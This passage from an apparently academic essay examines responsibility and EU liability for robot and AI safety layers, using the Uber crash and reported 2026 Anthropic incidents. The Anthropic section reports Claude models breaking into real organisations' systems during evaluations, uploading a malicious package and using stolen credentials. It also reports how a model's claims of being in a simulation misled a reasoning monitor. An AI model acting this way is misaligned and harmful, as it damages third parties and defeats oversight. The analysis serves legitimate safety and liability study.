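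Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, use diagrams to record who has which job. The diagrams link each actor to a decision, action or omission, and label the link as a role, a cause, a moral responsibility or a legal liability. Engineers draw one diagram of the planned roles and another of what did or could go wrong. They check the tasks against prompts such as "missing", "late", "insufficient" and "overloaded", and ask how each failure would change the links. For example, a person who fails in a role may become morally responsible or legally liable.

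The table applies these ideas to five ways a shield can fail. It shows where an investigation of each should start, though the facts of a case may lead elsewhere.

| Failure | Example | Prompt | Gap most likely to arise | Who should answer first | Who else may have to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | A refund rule requires an identity check but sets no maximum | Insufficient | Semantic | Whoever wrote and approved the specification | A client who left the maximum out of the written policy |
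| Wrong model | The braking table assumes a dry floor | Incorrect | Semantic, and responsibility if nobody could have foreseen the condition | Whoever built the environment model | An operator who knew of the assumption and ran the robot on a wet floor |
| Faulty code | The shield reads the wrong row of a correct table | Incorrect | Usually none, since testing could have found the error | The firm that wrote and tested the code | An integrator who changed the data format |
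| Disabled layer | An integrator switches the shield off to stop false alarms | Missing | Responsibility, if several people made the decision | Whoever switched it off or approved this | A designer whose shield was unusable because of false alarms |
| Ignored alarm | A supervisor dismisses a warning that the robot is slipping | Late or overloaded | Responsibility, if the supervisor had no real chance to respond | The supervisor, if there was time to act | An employer who gave one person too many robots to watch |

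A liability gap could follow any of these failures, because compensation depends on the law as well as on who was at fault.

If the shield's designers wrote the rules, the model and the code themselves, they are the first people to consider responsible when any of these is wrong. The argument that responsibility passes to them is much weaker when the failure comes from a disabled layer or an ignored alarm.

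### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving system, and a backup driver sat behind the wheel. The fullest public account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

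The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's system took over. Volvo had made this possible, and both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

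Uber's system had no equal substitute. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't predict her path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber was concerned about false alarms, it had programmed the system to wait one second before braking in an emergency. The system would then brake hard only if this could still prevent a collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent this one, so the system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began to slow the car gradually.

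Matthias's argument might excuse Uber's engineers for some of the classifier's mistakes. It doesn't excuse the one-second delay or the rule against braking hard just to soften a crash, because people wrote both rules and could predict their effects. Uber also chose to test on public roads with Volvo's factory braking off, though that braking might have saved Herzberg. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system and its own could run together, which suggests that it could have done so earlier.

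The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was the last safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and its supervisors rarely checked the cameras that filmed the operators.

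The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil actions for damages. Prosecutors decided whether to bring criminal charges. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) reviewed the case because Maricopa County's prosecutors had previously worked with Uber. In March 2019, the office found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

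Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) records the conviction and a three-year term of supervised probation.

Vasquez partly fits Elish's description. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. People are bad at watching for rare failures in automated systems, and Uber had done little to help. But an attentive driver would not have needed to respond instantly, and watching a show was a serious failure when her job was mostly to watch the road. Holding her to account was less unfair than holding nobody at Uber to account in court.

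Ryan and colleagues list Uber's liability for the inactive braking as "not tested", along with its liability for weak risk analysis, poor safety culture and limited monitoring of drivers. They call the settlement a missed opportunity to test these questions. Public reports don't identify who made the decisions, so the problem of many hands remains inside the company.

### The Anthropic incidents

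In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each model had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional target. The instructions set no limits on where the model could search. They stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected.

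Isolating a machine from the internet is a simple enforcement layer, since it blocks every action that would reach an outside system. Here it was missing, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the test environment, knew. Anthropic had also removed the safeguards that accompany its released models, to measure what the models could do without them. As with the Uber car, removing one layer made the others more important. Ignorance is a weak excuse for either company, because Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs as the tests ran, would have helped expose the problem.

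In its July post, Anthropic attributed the failure to a misunderstanding with its partner, but approached the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It cited a "blameless postmortem" culture, in which investigators try to prevent a repeat without assigning fault. This commits Anthropic to repairing the system but doesn't quite admit sole blame. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) placed the misconfiguration in a third party's environment. The two statements are compatible because one company can make a mistake in work that another had a duty to check.

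At first, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, with the test setup more at fault than the models' behaviour. The models appeared to misidentify the systems they attacked as part of the exercise. If so, the people who built and checked the test environment would bear the most responsibility.

Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in September, after finding a fourth incident and studying the original three more closely. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

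Researchers reran parts of that test with stronger signs that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions didn't change much until the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers recreated the situation in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

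These results support the view that an agent's trainer remains responsible when an enforcement layer fails. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but also that its models should behave well when other layers fail. It agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate independently, with access to Anthropic's staff and records.

The agent can also weaken the layer meant to catch it. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have detected the incidents. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour, but one type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. The monitor's designers are responsible for relying on those statements, and the model's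 trainers are responsible for a model that made them despite strong evidence to the contrary.

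## How product liability and the EU AI Act treat an enforcement layer

In the European Union, a person injured by a defective robot can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes clear that this rule also covers software. The directive applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Member states have until the same date to write the new directive into national law, so it isn't yet known how courts will treat a shield.

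Unlike product liability law, the EU's AI Act sets duties that regulators enforce whether or not anyone has been hurt. These duties apply to firms that make or use AI systems.

### When a shield counts as a product

Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, but information and bare source code are not. A shield that a supplier delivers as a working program is therefore a product, but a consultant's report on how often a robot slips probably isn't.

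A shield built into a robot is also a component. The robot's manufacturer is liable for damage caused by any defective component that it installed or agreed to. The component's maker is liable too if a defect in the component made the robot defective. A firm that builds a robot for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so an integrator can't avoid liability by never selling the robot.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, foreseeable uses, and any ability to keep learning. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to prevent it. The directive's example is a smoke alarm, and a shield seems to fit the description just as well.

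But not every crash proves a defect. If the shield's limit allowed the risk that caused a collision, a court would have to decide whether that limit was as safe as the public could expect.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used for work. A customer may have a claim if a language-model agent deletes their family photos, but not if it wrongly refuses them a refund, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. Many of the mistakes that tool-call rules prevent cause only financial loss, so customers would have to rely on contract law or other national rules.

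### A dry-floor shield on a wet floor

Suppose a supplier sells the braking table as a program, and the manual says the program assumes a dry floor. An integrator installs it in a delivery robot and runs the robot in its own warehouse, where the floor is often wet. The robot is five cells from a visitor at speed 2, and the shield lets it keep that speed. When the robot next tries to brake, it slips and hits the visitor.

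The claim against the integrator is strong. Wet floors were normal in this warehouse, and people there could expect the robot to stop on them. Warning signs wouldn't be enough, because a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. The integrator also can't reduce what it owes the visitor by blaming the supplier or pointing to a contract. It could owe less if the visitor was also at fault, for instance by stepping over a barrier.

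The claim against the supplier is harder because the visitor first has to show that the shield was defective. The supplier will point to its manual, which a court must take into account. The visitor can reply that wet floors are foreseeable in warehouses, and that a safety product should not fail on them without any signal. This reply is stronger if the supplier advertised the shield for warehouses in general. The visitor must show more than that the supplier could have sold a more cautious table allowing for one slip, since a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

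Even if the shield was defective, the supplier has another defence. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design, or to instructions the product's manufacturer gave the component maker. Here the integrator designed a robot for wet floors around a shield meant for dry ones, so the defence would probably succeed and the integrator would have to pay.

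Suppose the supplier never documented the assumption. The integrator is still liable to the visitor, because it is responsible for the components it installs. But the supplier has lost its best argument, because nothing in the shield's presentation limited it to dry floors. A court could therefore more easily find the shield defective. The supplier would also find it harder to blame the robot's design, since the integrator had no warning that the shield was unsuitable.

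The supplier might still escape liability if the integrator had ordered a shield for dry floors, because the fault would then lie in the integrator's instructions. The supplier is unlikely to succeed by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect. That defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the supplier knew, and wheels are well known to slip on wet floors.

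If both firms are liable, the visitor can recover the full amount from either. The firm that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. But the integrator bears the cost alone if the supplier was a small enterprise when it put the shield on the market and the integrator agreed by contract not to seek repayment.

### Proving what went wrong

The visitor has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the two firms hold most of the evidence. Once the visitor has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the firms to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also require a firm to compile a new document from evidence the firm already holds. If the dry-floor assumption exists only in the environment model's code, a court could probably make the supplier extract and explain it.

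The court must presume that a product is defective if:

- the firm fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to provide;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage; or
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.

Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Firms can rebut all of these presumptions.

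Someone injured by a neural network's decision may well need that last presumption, but someone injured because of the braking table may not, since an expert can find the flaw by reading the table. A shield that people can inspect makes its supplier easier to sue, but it also helps a careful supplier show that its product was sound.

### Updates and continued learning

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product. The European Union's product liability directive removes this defence when the defect comes from something within the manufacturer's control: software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, directly or through another firm.

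If the supplier sends out a revised table that wrongly permits speed 3 at five cells, the supplier is liable for that error even if the original table was correct. If the integrator instead gives the robot a new top speed that the table doesn't list, the integrator is the more obvious defendant because it made the change.

The product liability directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates. But if the shield becomes unsafe without one, a supplier able to provide it can't rely on the defence that the defect arose later.

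A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour through learning also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Arguing that nobody can answer for what a machine has taught itself is therefore a weak defence to a claim for compensation, whatever the argument's moral force.

Liability normally expires ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification, which can include continuous learning, starts a new period.

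### When a change requires a new assessment

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include certain medical devices and tools for screening job applicants. The provider, usually the firm that markets the system under its own name, must carry out a conformity assessment before releasing it. This assessment checks the system against requirements such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight.

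The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after such a change, even if the system stays with the same user. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications.

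Changing only the enforcement layer may be enough to require a new assessment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, suggests that official guidance should cover changes to filters, guardrails and safety thresholds. Raising a shield's risk limit from 5% to 10%, for example, could require a new assessment. If the first assessment had covered limits up to 10%, the change would have been foreseen and might not need a new one. Providers therefore have a strategic choice about how much the first assessment should cover. If a shield recomputes itself from new data, the provider would have to set out beforehand how far it may change.

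Retraining the agent can also be a substantial modification, even if the shield's mathematical guarantee remains valid. A guarantee against collisions doesn't show that the retrained agent is still accurate or treats different groups fairly.

The rules are harder to apply when several systems work together. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses those ratings to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. An update to the first system that was planned in its original assessment is probably not a substantial modification, but it can make the second system less reliable even though nobody has changed that system. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on modification and on duties along the supply chain.

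### Duties along the supply chain

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, another firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or makes an ordinary system high-risk by changing its purpose. An integrator that loosens a shield enough to substantially modify the system could therefore take on all the provider's duties.

The original provider then ceases to be the provider of that system, but it must give the new provider technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". It is exempt from this duty if it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Component suppliers have a separate duty to agree in writing with the provider on the information and assistance the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are mostly exempt from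 that duty.

A dry-floor assumption would belong in such an agreement, but these rules probably won't apply directly to the warehouse robot. The robot is a machine, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Those requirements must reflect a list of AI Act provisions that includes risk management and record-keeping but not Article 25. For this robot, product liability is therefore a stronger reason than the AI Act to write the assumption down.

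### What applies now and what has been postponed

The Digital Omnibus also postponed most of the high-risk duties, including those in Article 25. The table combines the Omnibus's dates with those in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| First prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
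| Transparency, such as labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements for machinery | By 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems released before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The law firm Cooley explains that this exemption covers a whole type and model, so one unit released in time covers later identical ones. A major redesign of the enforcement layer after that date could end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

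The new liability rules therefore start about a year before the first high-risk duties. Until these postponed duties apply, a claimant can't use a breach of them to have a defect presumed, though a breach of other safety law could still lead to that presumption. Once a logging requirement applies, a product that can't keep the required log will be presumed defective.

### The records each party needs

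A firm that relies on one of the directive's defences must prove it, which is difficult without records made at the time. The integrator in the wet-floor case also operated the robot, but the integrator and operator are often separate firms. The following division is a practical suggestion that neither law lists.

| Record | Supplier | Integrator | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and version | Each version of the rule, environment model and shield, and who approved it | What it asked the supplier to build, and which version each robot has | Which version was running, and when |
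| Assumptions | The list sent with each version, known failure modes, and proof of delivery | How it checked each assumption against the site | Changes in conditions, such as a leak |
| Log of interventions | What the shield records and how to read it | Tests showing that the log works on the finished robot | The logs and alarms, and how staff responded |
| Test results after each update | Tests of the new shield against its specification | Tests of the whole robot after any change to the agent, shield or sensors | When each update was installed |
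| Authority to disable the layer | When it is safe to switch the shield off | Who may approve this, and how the robot prevents others from doing it | Who switched it off, when, why and for how long |

In the wet-floor case, a log of interventions alone would have omitted the most important decision, which was the shield permitting speed 2 at five cells. If the agent then slowed down by itself, the first entry would appear when the robot was one cell away and could no longer stop. The log should therefore also include the actions the shield permitted, with the sensor readings it used.

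Ten years is a sensible minimum for keeping the documents, and the period should restart after any substantial modification. Storing every sensor reading for that long may be impractical, but a firm should at least keep the readings from before each accident or near miss.

Who can disable the shield matters because switching it off may be a substantial modification. An operator who does this without the manufacturer's consent, in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and then puts the more dangerous robot back into service may become liable as its manufacturer.
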